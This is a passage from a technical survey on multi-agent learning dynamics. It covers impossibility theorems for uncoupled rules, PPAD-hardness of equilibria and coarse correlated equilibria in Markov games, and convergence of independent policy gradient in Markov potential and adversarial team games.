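The argument relies on changing one player's payoffs while keeping the others' fixed. This is impossible in a two-player zero-sum game, because each player's payoffs determine the other's. Hart and Mas-Colell give this as the reason uncoupled rules can converge in zero-sum games and other special families.

### Gradient play with a fixed rate ratio

The theorem still applies when the players use different learning rates. If player $i$ follows its own gradient with learning rate $\eta_i$, then $F_i = \eta_i \nabla_{x_i} u_i$ depends only on $u_i$ and the current strategies, so the rule is uncoupled for any constant rates. Since a matrix game is a Markov game with one state, no fixed ratio of learning rates makes policy gradient converge in all general-sum Markov games.

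Jordan's game shows this directly. Player 1's gradient is $1-2x_2$, and the other gradients follow the same pattern. Small deviations from the even mix grow or shrink at rates $\lambda$ with $\lambda^3 = -8\eta_1\eta_2\eta_3$, and two of the three solutions have positive real part $(\eta_1\eta_2\eta_3)^{1/3}$. The even mix is therefore unstable at every ratio of step sizes. However, the theorem concerns all players' strategies together and does not exclude a guarantee for one of them. If player 1 learns much more slowly than the other two, its strategy stays close to an even mix, as in matching pennies, while theirs swing between their extremes.

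Leslie and Collins prove convergence for a many-player version of matching pennies when the players' speeds are far enough apart. With three players, their game is Jordan's game with one player's actions renamed. Their result is compatible with the one above because their players move towards softmax responses at a fixed temperature $\tau$, and this rule does not come to rest at exact equilibria. At $(0.51, 0.5, 0.5)$ with $a_3 = 1.04$, player 1's two actions have the same payoff, so its softmax response is 0.5 and it moves away from 0.51.

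The price of this escape is a wide rate gap. Suppose each player is $r$ times slower than the next. Near the even mix, the condition for convergence works out as

$$\left(r + 1 + \frac1r\right)^2 > 1 + \frac{1}{(2\tau)^3}.$$

The ratio $r$ must exceed about 10 at $\tau = 0.1$ and about 350 at $\tau = 0.01$. Approximating the equilibrium more closely requires a larger ratio, and no finite ratio works at $\tau = 0$.

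### A game that defeats coupled rules too

*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement that the rule be uncoupled and allows any deterministic rule that maps the players' current strategies continuously to the next ones, even if it uses everyone's payoffs. It proves that no such rule converges to the set of Nash equilibria in a particular variant of rock-paper-scissors, a two-player game with three actions each.

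The obstacle is the shape of this game's equilibrium set, a closed loop of six straight segments inside the four-dimensional space of strategy pairs. A continuous rule that drew every point steadily into the loop would deform that space, which has no hole, into a ring. This is topologically impossible, so some starting points must stay away from the equilibria. Milionis and colleagues make this argument precise with the Conley index, a topological measure of a set that attracts the points around it.

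The game is degenerate, meaning it depends on exact coincidences among its payoffs, and almost all games are nondegenerate. But the result extends to approximate equilibria for a set of games with positive volume. With payoffs between 0 and 1, no continuous memoryless rule converges in these games to the strategy pairs at which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy alone, for $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.09.

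The theorem is a weaker obstacle to learning than its informal statement suggests, because it uses a strict definition of convergence. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the rule "pick one equilibrium and walk straight towards it" reaches an equilibrium from every starting point in every game, including this one. The theorem also requires some quantity to fall along every path until play reaches an equilibrium, and to have the same value at all equilibria in one connected piece. The straight-line rule fails this requirement because it drives play away from most of the loop of equilibria towards a single point on it.

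### Memory, randomness and extra state

Both theorems concern deterministic rules that depend only on current play, and relaxing either condition changes the result. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 whenever one exists. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026) review later results of this kind in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*. Remembering only one period is not enough in general, but in every finite game, random experimentation with finite memory can bring play close to equilibrium.

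Some of these methods, such as regret testing, work even if players never see their opponents' actions. In regret testing, a player keeps one mixed strategy for a long stretch, then draws a new one at random if some other action would have done clearly better. The search stops when all players happen to have strategies that pass this test at once, so the expected time can grow exponentially with the number of actions.

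Players can also keep extra internal variables and stay deterministic. In Jordan's game, suppose each player follows its gradient plus $k$ times an estimate of how fast that gradient is changing, which it computes using a running average of recent gradients. If all learning rates are 1 and the average tracks the gradient quickly, play that starts near the even mix converges to it when $k$ is between 1/4 and 1. Play spirals inward instead of outward because each player now responds to how its opponents' strategies are changing.

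Extragradient steps also look ahead, and they converge in matching pennies, but the look-ahead is too weak to make them converge in Jordan's game. With learning rates of 0.1, they multiply small deviations from equilibrium by about 1.10 per step, compared with 1.11 for plain gradient steps. The look-ahead correction is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so at small rates it is too small to offset the push away from equilibrium, which is proportional to the rate itself.

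Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, prove a general version of the positive result. For any finite game that satisfies a mild regularity condition and has an isolated equilibrium at which every player uses all its actions, there are uncoupled rules with extra state that converge to this equilibrium from nearby. Each player needs to see only its own payoffs.

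However, Toonsi and Shamma also construct pairs of games such that any rule that converges locally to the mixed equilibrium of one game fails to do so in the other. The theorem's rule must therefore be chosen for each game, which would generally require knowing every player's payoffs. For some equilibria, the rule's extra variables must be unstable on their own. Such a rule is hard to reconcile with the natural requirement that a player end up with a best response if its payoffs stop changing.

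### PPAD and the cost of computing an equilibrium

Convergence in the limit may still be useless in practice if it takes too long. The theory of how long it takes rests on a problem called End-of-Line. Two circuits, one computing the next node and the other the previous one, describe a directed graph with up to $2^m$ nodes, in which every node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out. Given a node where a path begins, the task is to find another end of a path. One must exist because the given path has to stop somewhere, but following the arrows can take exponentially many steps. PPAD is the class of problems that reduce to End-of-Line in polynomial time, and no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for all of them.

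Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum matrix game is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PPAD. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou introduced the method behind this result, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended it to two players. The problem remains PPAD-complete for approximate equilibria whose error shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. Both hardness results carry over to general-sum Markov games because matrix games are a special case.

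Suppose an independent method such as policy gradient brought both players of every general-sum game within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium, after a number of episodes polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the game. One computer could then play both sides and solve every problem in PPAD in randomized polynomial time. A polynomial bound like that of Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich is therefore very unlikely to extend to general-sum equilibria, even if the players coordinate and know the game fully. The hardness result is worst-case, so fast convergence in particular games remains possible.

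Equilibria are somewhat easier to compute if a fixed error is allowed. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a classical algorithm finds an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of a game with $N$ actions per player in time $N^{O(\log N)}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon$. This quasi-polynomial running time lies between polynomial and exponential. In 2016 Aviad Rubinstein showed, under an assumption known as "ETH for PPAD", that it is nearly the best possible for some fixed $\varepsilon$.

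Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, report that the best known polynomial-time algorithm for two players guarantees an error of about 0.31. They also prove, under the same assumption, that for every $\varepsilon$ below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which finding an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time.

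Zero-sum payoffs alone do not make a problem easy. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (2026) proves that finding a stationary point of a min-max problem is PPAD-hard even if the objective is a polynomial of degree 3. Zero-sum Markov games avoid this hardness because their additional structure lets Shapley's iteration solve them one state at a time.

### Can each step of a convergent rule be cheap?

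PPAD-hardness does not rule out a rule that takes little compute at every step and always converges, because the rule could take exponentially many steps. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no such rule exists unless all PPAD problems have polynomial-time algorithms. The conjecture covers far more than uncoupled learning because it allows the rule to use every player's payoffs.

The proof for the straight-line rule supposes that a circuit could compute the direction of movement at any point in polynomial time. A single query to the circuit would then give a line that contains an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues show how to find all equilibria on a given line in polynomial time, so that query would be enough to solve the game.

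A broader theorem covers any convergent rule with an efficiently computable measure of progress that improves at every step until play reaches an equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium would then be a local search problem, in which each step moves to a better neighbour. This would place PPAD inside PLS, the class of local search problems, and most researchers consider that unlikely.

For rules without such a measure the conjecture is open, and Biggar and colleagues explain why it may stay open for some time. In a standard proof, an algorithm would query the rule at polynomially many points and compute an equilibrium from the answers. They show that an adversary can answer every query with a small step of a simple learning rule that anyone could compute, and still extend these answers to a full rule that always converges. The answers therefore give no information about where the equilibrium is.

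### Coarse correlated equilibria

Weaker kinds of equilibrium are easier to reach in matrix games. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint actions such that no player would gain by always playing one fixed action instead. One example is the uniform distribution over the six cells of Shapley's three-by-three game in which someone wins. Each player wins half the time under this distribution, but would win only a third of the time by switching to any fixed action.

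Independent learners can easily find coarse correlated equilibria in a matrix game. If every player has no regret, meaning that its average reward approaches that of its best fixed action in hindsight, then the empirical distribution of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Many simple learning rules have the no-regret property, though the players' strategies may keep cycling.

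This connection does not hold in Markov games. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) reviews the known obstacles. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang proved in 2023 that computing a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium of a discounted general-sum Markov game is PPAD-hard. In a stationary equilibrium, the distribution over joint actions depends only on the current state. Turn-based games suggest why correlation does not help. Only one player acts in each state, so there is nothing to correlate, and a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

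The problem stays hard even if a single player controls all the transitions, a restriction that helps in zero-sum games. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves that this case is PPAD-hard when the allowed error shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. Its theorem for a constant error relied on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which says that satisfying most of the constraints in certain circuit problems is still PPAD-hard. Deng and colleagues note that OpenAI has since reported a proof of that conjecture, which would make the constant-error theorem unconditional too.

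Policies that change over time avoid the difficulty. In a game with a fixed number of rounds, one can work backwards from the last round and solve a linear program for each state. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang also gave a decentralized learning method with polynomial complexity, but its players need shared random bits, which fully independent learners lack, both during learning and when they play the learned policy.

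Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) showed that in general-sum Markov games with a fixed number of rounds, it is PPAD-hard for players to achieve no regret by learning independently, even when they all follow the same method. If independent learners achieved no regret in polynomially many episodes, the policies they played would form a short list of policy pairs, and playing a random pair from the list would be a coarse correlated equilibrium. Finding such a list is hard even for an algorithm that knows the entire game.

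### A quasi-polynomial method for independent learners

Yorulmaz and colleagues show what independent learners can still achieve. Their method covers general-sum Markov games with any number of players, and each player compares its strategy with alternatives that may depend on the whole history of play. At every state and step, each player runs an optimistic update based on the previous episode's estimates.

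A player who deviates early in an episode changes how often they reach each later state. These frequencies also depend on the opponents' early choices, which keep changing as the opponents learn. A fair comparison at step $h$ therefore weights the episodes unevenly, and the player cannot observe how the weights change.

Yorulmaz and colleagues control this drift with a rate gap across the steps of an episode. Over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, every player updates its policy for step $h$ at the rate

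$$\eta_h = \eta_0\, T^{-\frac{3(H-h)+1}{3H+1}}.$$

The learning rate is small at early steps, so the weights on later steps hardly move, and large enough at later steps for the policies there to adapt. With $H = 3$, $\eta_0 = 1$ and a million episodes, the three rates are about 0.00006, 0.004 and 0.25. All players use the same schedule, so no player has to be the slow one.

The average error falls as $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$. Halving it takes about 10 times as many episodes when $H = 3$ and about 1,300 times as many when $H = 10$. For discounted games, the players learn only the first $L$ steps and act uniformly at random afterwards. Since later rewards count for little, $L$ only has to grow with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For a fixed discount factor, the number of episodes is then quasi-polynomial, of order $(1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ up to factors that depend on the game.

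The bound is still far too large for practical use. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $L$ is 51, and the theorem requires more than $10^{66}$ episodes, even assuming that players learn the exact value of each of their actions after every episode. Players who see only their own rewards must also explore and hold their policies fixed over blocks of episodes, and the guarantee requires every state to be reached with some minimum probability. In simulations on four small games, the error fell over 1,000 episodes when players learned exact values and over 500,000 episodes when they saw only their own rewards.

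Yorulmaz and colleagues complement this with a lower bound. For every fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a short list of policies that forms a coarse correlated equilibrium with polynomially small error, if "ETH for PPAD" holds. They adapt the argument of Foster, Golowich and Kakade, which proceeds in three stages:

1. From a hard two-player matrix game with $n$ actions, construct a Markov game that lasts $H$ rounds, where $H$ is of order $\log n$.
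2. Suppose the list has polynomially many entries. A deviating player can use the history of play to work out which entry is in use, which takes a number of rounds of order the logarithm of the length of the list, and can then exploit it. If no deviation pays, some entry must contain a near-equilibrium of the matrix game in some round.
3. Check every entry and every round. This takes polynomial time, so a fast way to find the list would give a fast way to solve the matrix game.

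Discounting gives later rounds less weight, so errors there grow by a factor of up to $\gamma^{-(H-1)}$. This factor is polynomial in $n$ when $H$ is of order $\log n$, but not for much longer games. Order $\log n$ rounds suffice only if the matrix game is hard at a constant error, which is why the proof needs Rubinstein's theorem and its stronger assumption rather than PPAD-hardness alone.

The theorem concerns short lists of independent policies, and so independent learners. It does not apply to methods with shared randomness, so the paper's conclusion overstates the result by describing it as ruling out any polynomial-time algorithm for coarse correlated equilibria in these games.

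### What the refutation of ETH changes

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions with at most three variables each. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes time $2^{\Omega(n)}$, meaning at least $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Their algorithms, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, describe them, take time

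$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

"ETH for PPAD" is a separate hypothesis about End-of-Line, with two forms. Under the original form, from Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, instances of description length $n$ take time $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$, where the tilde hides factors polylogarithmic in $n$. Deng and colleagues observe that the new algorithms do not directly contradict this form, because they reduce the exponent only by such a factor.

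The new algorithms disprove the strict form, $2^{\Omega(n)}$ without the tilde. A circuit of size proportional to $n$ can check whether a node is another end of a path. A standard encoding, also used by Brunner and colleagues, introduces one variable and a few short conditions for each gate, turning the circuit into a 3-SAT problem whose number of variables is proportional to $n$. The 3-SAT algorithm then solves End-of-Line in time $2^{o(n)}$.

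The lower bound of Yorulmaz and colleagues, as written, depends on the strict form of their assumption, which is false. This is easy to fix, because their proof uses the assumption only through Rubinstein's theorem, and Deng and colleagues derive the same quasi-polynomial bound from the original form.

| Hypothesis | Status | Results that rest on it |
|---|---|---|
| Some PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithm | Open | Hardness of Nash equilibria and of stationary coarse correlated equilibria |
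| End-of-Line takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$ | Open | Rubinstein's bound; the lower bound of Yorulmaz and colleagues, once repaired |
| End-of-Line takes time $2^{\Omega(n)}$ | False | None that need it |
| 3-SAT takes time $2^{\Omega(n)}$ (ETH) | False | None of the results above |

The repaired lower bound could also hold if End-of-Line had much faster algorithms. Rubinstein's reduction turns an End-of-Line instance of size $m$ into a matrix game with roughly $N = 2^{\sqrt m}$ actions. Time $2^m$ therefore corresponds to $N^{\log N}$, and a polynomial-time algorithm for the matrix game would solve End-of-Line in time of about $2^{O(\sqrt m)}$. An End-of-Line algorithm that takes $2^{m^{0.9}}$ time would refute the original form of "ETH for PPAD", but the lower bound would still rule out polynomial-time independent learning as long as End-of-Line cannot be solved in close to $2^{\sqrt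 m}$ time.

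## Cooperative games and other classes with convergence proofs

The hardness results apply to games with unrestricted rewards, but several restricted classes besides zero-sum games have convergence theorems. Most of these theorems cover Markov potential games, which include cooperative games. In a Markov potential game, when one player changes its policy alone, its gain equals the change in a single potential function $\Phi$ shared by all players. Policy gradient with equal learning rates converges to a Nash equilibrium in all these games, though not always to a good one.

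### One function that every player climbs

In a Markov potential game, as Leonardos and colleagues show, each player's value splits into two parts,

$$V_i(\pi) = \Phi(\pi) + U_i(\pi_{-i}),$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other players' policies. Player $i$ cannot affect $U_i$, so its gradient is the gradient of $\Phi$ with respect to its own policy. When all players take a gradient step at the same time, each using only its own rewards, the joint step is a single step of gradient ascent on $\Phi$. None of them needs to know that $\Phi$ exists.

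Suppose the gradient of $\Phi$ changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, and let $\Delta_i$ be the change in player $i$'s policy when its learning rate is $\eta_i$. The properties of the projection and the bound on the gradient together give

$$\Phi(\pi^{\text{new}}) - \Phi(\pi) \ge \sum_i \Big(\frac{1}{\eta_i} - \frac{\beta}{2}\Big)\|\Delta_i\|^2.$$

If every learning rate is below $2/\beta$, $\Phi$ increases whenever any player changes its policy. Since $\Phi$ is bounded, the steps must become small. A player that takes small steps has little first-order improvement left, so by gradient dominance it can gain little by deviating. The learning rates can be equal or different, so no player has to learn more slowly than the others.

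Convergence can fail if the learning rates are too large. Suppose a cooperative game pays both players 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If they choose A with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the shared reward is $2pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, with derivatives $3q-1$ and $3p-1$. Here $\beta = 3$, so rates below 2/3 are safe. With rates of 1, players who start at $p = 1$ and $q = 0$ swap actions in every round and never earn anything.

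Leonardos and colleagues prove that a Markov game is a Markov potential game if every state is a potential game and the players' actions do not affect the transitions. Otherwise the split above can fail. In one of their examples, two players repeat a battle of the sexes for as long as both choose the first action. If they choose it with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the second part of player $i$'s value is $u_i(\pi_{-i})/(1-\gamma pq)$, which depends on player $i$'s own policy through the denominator. Conversely, a Markov potential game can contain a state that is zero-sum on its own.

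### Convergence rates in Markov potential games

For exact gradients, Leonardos and colleagues prove that equal-rate policy gradient reaches an ε-approximate equilibrium within

$$\frac{16\,n\gamma D^2 S A_{\max}\Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2}$$

iterations, where $n$ is the number of players, $A_{\max}$ the largest number of actions, $\Phi_{\max}$ the largest value of $\Phi$ and $D$ a mismatch coefficient. The theorem guarantees that at least one policy profile from the run is an approximate equilibrium, and the players would have to find out which.

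If the players estimate their gradients from single episodes with REINFORCE, the bound is of order $\varepsilon^{-6}$ episodes. Each player explores with probability $\varepsilon^2$, so the variance of its estimates is of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$. To keep this noise's effect at order $\varepsilon^2$, the learning rate must be of order $\varepsilon^4$, and climbing $\Phi$ then takes on the order of $1/(\varepsilon^2\cdot\varepsilon^4)$ episodes. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore multiplies the bound by 64, compared with about 5,800 in the theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues, where the slow player also has to wait for its opponent.

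Leonardos and colleagues tested the practical counterpart of the exact-gradient rule on a game with eight agents and four facilities. Each agent earns more when more agents share its facility, but if more than four share one, everyone moves to a bad state with a large penalty. They leave that state only by spreading out evenly. All ten runs with a common learning rate of 0.0001 reached the expected equilibrium, as did all ten runs in which each agent drew its own rate between 0.00005 and 0.0005. The runs with different rates converged faster because some of the rates were larger. The theorem requires a rate of about $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$, so its guarantee is very conservative, although runs with a rate of 0.001 did not converge consistently.

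*Gradient play in stochastic games* gives a bound with the same two exponents, but on the average squared gain from deviating over the whole run. With exact gradients, the gain from deviating from the current policies also goes to zero. The bound on the number of steps grows with the sum of the players' numbers of actions, whereas the bound for a central controller that chooses joint actions grows with their product. For ten players with four actions each, the sum is 40 and the product is about a million. The controller's advantage is that its gradient steps find the best joint policy.

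The sample-based method in that paper also has two timescales. All players hold their policies fixed for a block of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rounds, while each estimates the rewards and transitions it faces, averaged over the others' actions. At the end of the block they all take one gradient step, and the cycle repeats on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ times. The players have equal roles, but they must agree on the block length.

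A plain policy gradient updates rarely visited states slowly, because the gradient at a state is proportional to the number of visits. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, drop this factor, so each player moves its policy at every state by $\eta$ times the expected values of its actions there. Their bounds do not depend explicitly on the number of states. The bounds also cover games with infinitely many states if each player's averaged action values are linear in known features. The players then need order $\varepsilon^{-5}$ samples.

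Natural policy gradient goes further and also removes the factor that makes softmax policies slow to adopt rare actions. Fox, McAleer and colleagues (2021), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*, write one step as

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \leftarrow \frac{\pi_i(a \mid s)}{Z}\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\,\bar{A}_i(s,a)\Big),$$

where $\bar{A}_i(s,a)$ is the extra reward from action $a$ compared with the current policy, averaged over the other players' actions, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. They prove that the current policies converge if all players use the same rule with a small constant learning rate. The proof needs more than a rising $\Phi$, because the rule can also stop at policies that are not equilibria. For example, it never raises a probability of exactly zero, so $p = 1$, $q = 0$ is a resting point in the coordination game.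 If all probabilities start above zero, however, an action that stays better than average keeps gaining probability, which excludes such limits.

Fox and colleagues give no convergence rate, and Ding and colleagues note that this kind of proof requires the resting points to be isolated. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound of order $\varepsilon^{-1}$, the same order as for a single agent. The proof assumes exact action values and a positive suboptimality gap, meaning that each player's best action stays better than its second-best by some margin.

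Barakat and colleagues extend the potential-game results to objectives that are not sums of rewards. Their method averages gradients over batches of episodes.

| Result | Iterations with exact gradients | Samples | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | Best policies of the run |
| *Gradient play in stochastic games* | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | Average over the run |
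| Ding and colleagues | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | Average over the run |
| Fox and colleagues | No rate | Not covered | Current policies |
| Sun and colleagues | $\varepsilon^{-1}$, with a suboptimality gap | Not covered | Approximate equilibrium |
| Barakat and colleagues | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-5}$, or $\varepsilon^{-4}$ with a simulator that can start anywhere | Approximate equilibrium |

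### Environments that react and states that players cannot see

*Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas et al., 2025) relaxes the assumption that the environment is fixed. In a performative game, the rewards and transitions depend on the policies that the players deploy, as when an AI assistant changes its users' preferences. The paper defines a performatively stable equilibrium, at which no player gains by deviating if the environment stays as the current policies have made it. It proves that such an equilibrium exists if the environment reacts smoothly to changes in the policies.

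Such an equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium up to an error proportional to

$$\delta = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\omega_r + \frac{\gamma\,\omega_p\sqrt{S}}{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

where $\omega_r$ and $\omega_p$ measure how strongly the rewards and transitions react to a change of policy. With two states, $\gamma = 0.9$ and both sensitivities at 0.001, $\delta$ is about 0.14, and the transitions account for more than nine tenths of it. Independent policy gradient and natural policy gradient still converge in order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ iterations, with an extra term for the reaction of the environment. In experiments on the facility game and on congestion games, natural policy gradient was more robust to such reactions.

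*Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies games in which each player has its own hidden state and sees only noisy observations of it. Only a player's own actions influence its state, and the players affect each other only through their rewards. An optimal policy may depend on the whole history of observations, so the paper assumes filter stability, meaning that each new observation multiplies the effect of older information on a player's beliefs by at most $1-\rho$.

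Players can then base their decisions on the last $m$ observations. If $\rho = 0.5$, seven observations reduce the effect of anything older to below 1%. With two possible observations and two actions, there are $2^7 \times 2^6 = 8{,}192$ such histories, and each becomes a state of a larger game. This larger game has an approximate potential, which is enough to prove that independent learners come close to equilibrium without communicating. The window grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so the number of histories is quasi-polynomial. So is the running time, which does not grow exponentially with the number of players.

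### One rule for cooperative and zero-sum games

Plain gradient steps at equal rates converge in cooperative games but cycle in zero-sum games, so a player who uses them has to know which kind of game it is in. Ding and colleagues prove that the optimistic gradient method with a slowly changing critic, which Wei and colleagues analysed for zero-sum games, converges in both. Under this method, each player simply tries to raise its own reward.

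In two-player cooperative Markov games, both players' current policies converge to equilibrium if the learning rate is below $(1-\gamma)/(32\sqrt{A})$, where $A$ is the number of actions per player, and the critic's rate does not fall too fast. With a critic rate of order $t^{-1/3}$, the average amount the players could gain by deviating falls as $T^{-1/6}$ over $T$ iterations in both cooperative and zero-sum games, so halving it takes 64 times as many iterations.

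Looking ahead does no harm in a cooperative game, as the related extragradient method illustrates. In the coordination game, one extragradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $p+q-\tfrac23$ by $1+3\eta+9\eta^2$ and $p-q$ by $1-3\eta+9\eta^2$. At $\eta = 0.05$ these factors are 1.17 and 0.87, against 1.15 and 0.85 for plain gradient steps. The correction that damps the circling in matching pennies therefore barely changes the gradient ascent here.

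Ding and colleagues' result removes the need to know the type of game or to give the players unequal roles. It does not cover games that mix the two types or have more than two players.

### Which equilibrium the players reach

None of these theorems guarantees convergence to the best joint outcome. In the coordination game, player 1's derivative is $3q-1$, so player 1 moves towards A only if player 2 plays A with probability above 1/3. If both start below 1/3, each raises the reward by moving towards B, and they end at (B,B) with half the reward of (A,A). *Gradient play in stochastic games* shows that in a Markov potential game, the strict equilibria, at which any player who deviates alone does worse, are exactly the strict local maxima of $\Phi$. It also shows that equilibria at which everyone uses every action are saddle points if $\Phi$ is not constant. Here (A,A) and (B,B) are the two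 local maxima, and $p = q = 1/3$ is the saddle point between them, with a reward of 2/3.

When the players disagree at the start, their learning rates decide the outcome. Let $\eta_p$ and $\eta_q$ be the rates for $p$ and $q$. For small steps, play ends at (B,B) exactly when

$$\sqrt{\eta_q}\,\big(p-\tfrac13\big) + \sqrt{\eta_p}\,\big(q-\tfrac13\big) < 0$$

at the start. At equal rates this means $p + q < 2/3$. As player 1 becomes slower, player 2's term loses its weight.

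| Player 2's rate divided by player 1's | Starts that end at (B,B) | Share of uniformly random starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $p+q < 0.667$ | 22% |
| 100 | $p + 0.1q < 0.367$ | 32% |
| Approaching infinity | $p < 0.333$ | 33% |

At a ratio of 100, the players always end at (B,B) if the slow player starts below 0.267 and always at (A,A) if it starts above 0.367, wherever the fast player starts. The slow player in effect performs gradient ascent on $\max(2p,\,1-p)$, its reward against a best-responding partner. This function has its minimum at $p = 1/3$ and a local maximum at each end. In a zero-sum game, every stationary point of the corresponding worst-case function is a global optimum. In this cooperative game, $p = 0$ is stationary but gives a reward of 1, while the optimum $p = 1$ gives 2.

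Starting from uniformly random play avoids the bad outcome in this game, because each player then chooses A with probability 1/2, which is above 1/3. Uniform initialization can fail when miscoordination is heavily penalized. Suppose the game also has a third action C that pays nothing, and both players lose 3 whenever exactly one of them chooses A. Against a uniformly random partner, A earns $-4/3$ on average, B earns $-2/3$ and C earns $-1$, so both players move away from A and end at (B,B).

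*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains why a central planner avoids this problem. The planner can treat a cooperative game as a single-agent problem over joint actions. This preserves the best achievable value, but separate players still don't know which of several optimal joint actions the others will choose.

### Independent learners that find the best joint outcome

Random experimentation can move players out of a bad equilibrium. In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen player at a time revises its action, picking each option with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{payoff}/\tau)$, where the payoff is computed against the other players' current actions. In a potential game, the long-run share of time spent at a joint action $a$ is then proportional to $\exp(\Phi(a)/\tau)$. In the coordination game at $\tau = 0.25$, the players spend 98% of their time at (A,A) in the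 long run. At $\tau = 0.1$ they spend nearly all their time there, but players who start at (B,B) need about 44,000 revisions on average to reach it.

Log-linear learning can favour the worse equilibrium in a potential game when the rewards are not shared. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if both hunt a stag, a hunter who goes for a hare always gets 3, and one who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. This game has a potential of 3 when both hunt hares, 1 when both hunt the stag and 0 otherwise. Log-linear learning therefore favours hares, although both hunters would prefer the payoff-dominant equilibrium, where they hunt the stag. Hare hunting is the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning it is the better choice over a wider range of beliefs about the other player. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* says that noisy independent learning generally selects risk-dominant over payoff-dominant equilibria.

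In 2023, Onur Unlu and Muhammed Sayin combined log-linear learning with updates of state values for cooperative Markov games and proved that play reaches the best equilibrium. Players update their value estimates only at the end of each learning episode, so the environment stays fixed while they search. They also have to respond to their teammates' current actions, which independent learners can't observe.

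Bora Yongacoglu, Gürdal Arslan and Serdar Yüksel removed that requirement in a 2022 paper. Their players see only the state, their own actions and their own costs. Each player evaluates its current policy with a variant of Q-learning on a fast timescale and explores policies on a slow one. Every player uses both timescales, so all players have the same role. Their joint policy converges in probability to a team optimum. The guarantee is asymptotic, and the search space is large, since even two players with two actions in each of ten states have about a million joint deterministic policies.

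### Teams with an adversary, and networks of zero-sum games

In an adversarial team game, several players share a cost and one adversary gains what they lose. Let $x$ be the team's policies, $y$ the adversary's, and $\Phi(x) = \max_y V(x,y)$. If the adversary best-responds after every step, the team members' independent gradient steps together descend $\Phi$, as the slow player's steps do in the two-player zero-sum game. Gradient dominance holds for each member separately, so it limits what any one member could gain at a stationary point by changing its policy alone. The team might still do better by changing several policies together, as in a cooperative game, which is the special case where the adversary is powerless.

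*Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis et al., 2023) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding these equilibria. The adversary's last best response is usually not its equilibrium policy because, as in matching pennies, many policies can be best responses. The algorithm therefore finds the adversary's policy at the end by solving a linear program. The team members learn independently, but the adversary has to compute best responses, and the linear program requires information about the game that independent learners don't have.

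A polymatrix game replaces the single opponent with a network. Each player plays a matrix game against each of its neighbours, uses the same strategy in all of them and adds up the payoffs. If the payoffs of all players always sum to zero, coarse correlated equilibria, which are much easier to find than Nash equilibria, are enough. Suppose the joint distribution $\sigma$ is a coarse correlated equilibrium with error $\varepsilon$, and let $\bar{x}_i$ be player $i$'s own mix of actions under $\sigma$. A deviating player's payoff depends only on its neighbours' separate mixes, so

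$$\sum_i \max_{x_i'} u_i(x_i', \bar{x}_{-i}) \;\le\; \sum_i u_i(\sigma) + n\varepsilon = n\varepsilon.$$

The payoffs also sum to zero when each player independently plays $\bar{x}_i$. The gains that players could make by deviating alone therefore add up to at most $n\varepsilon$, so these strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

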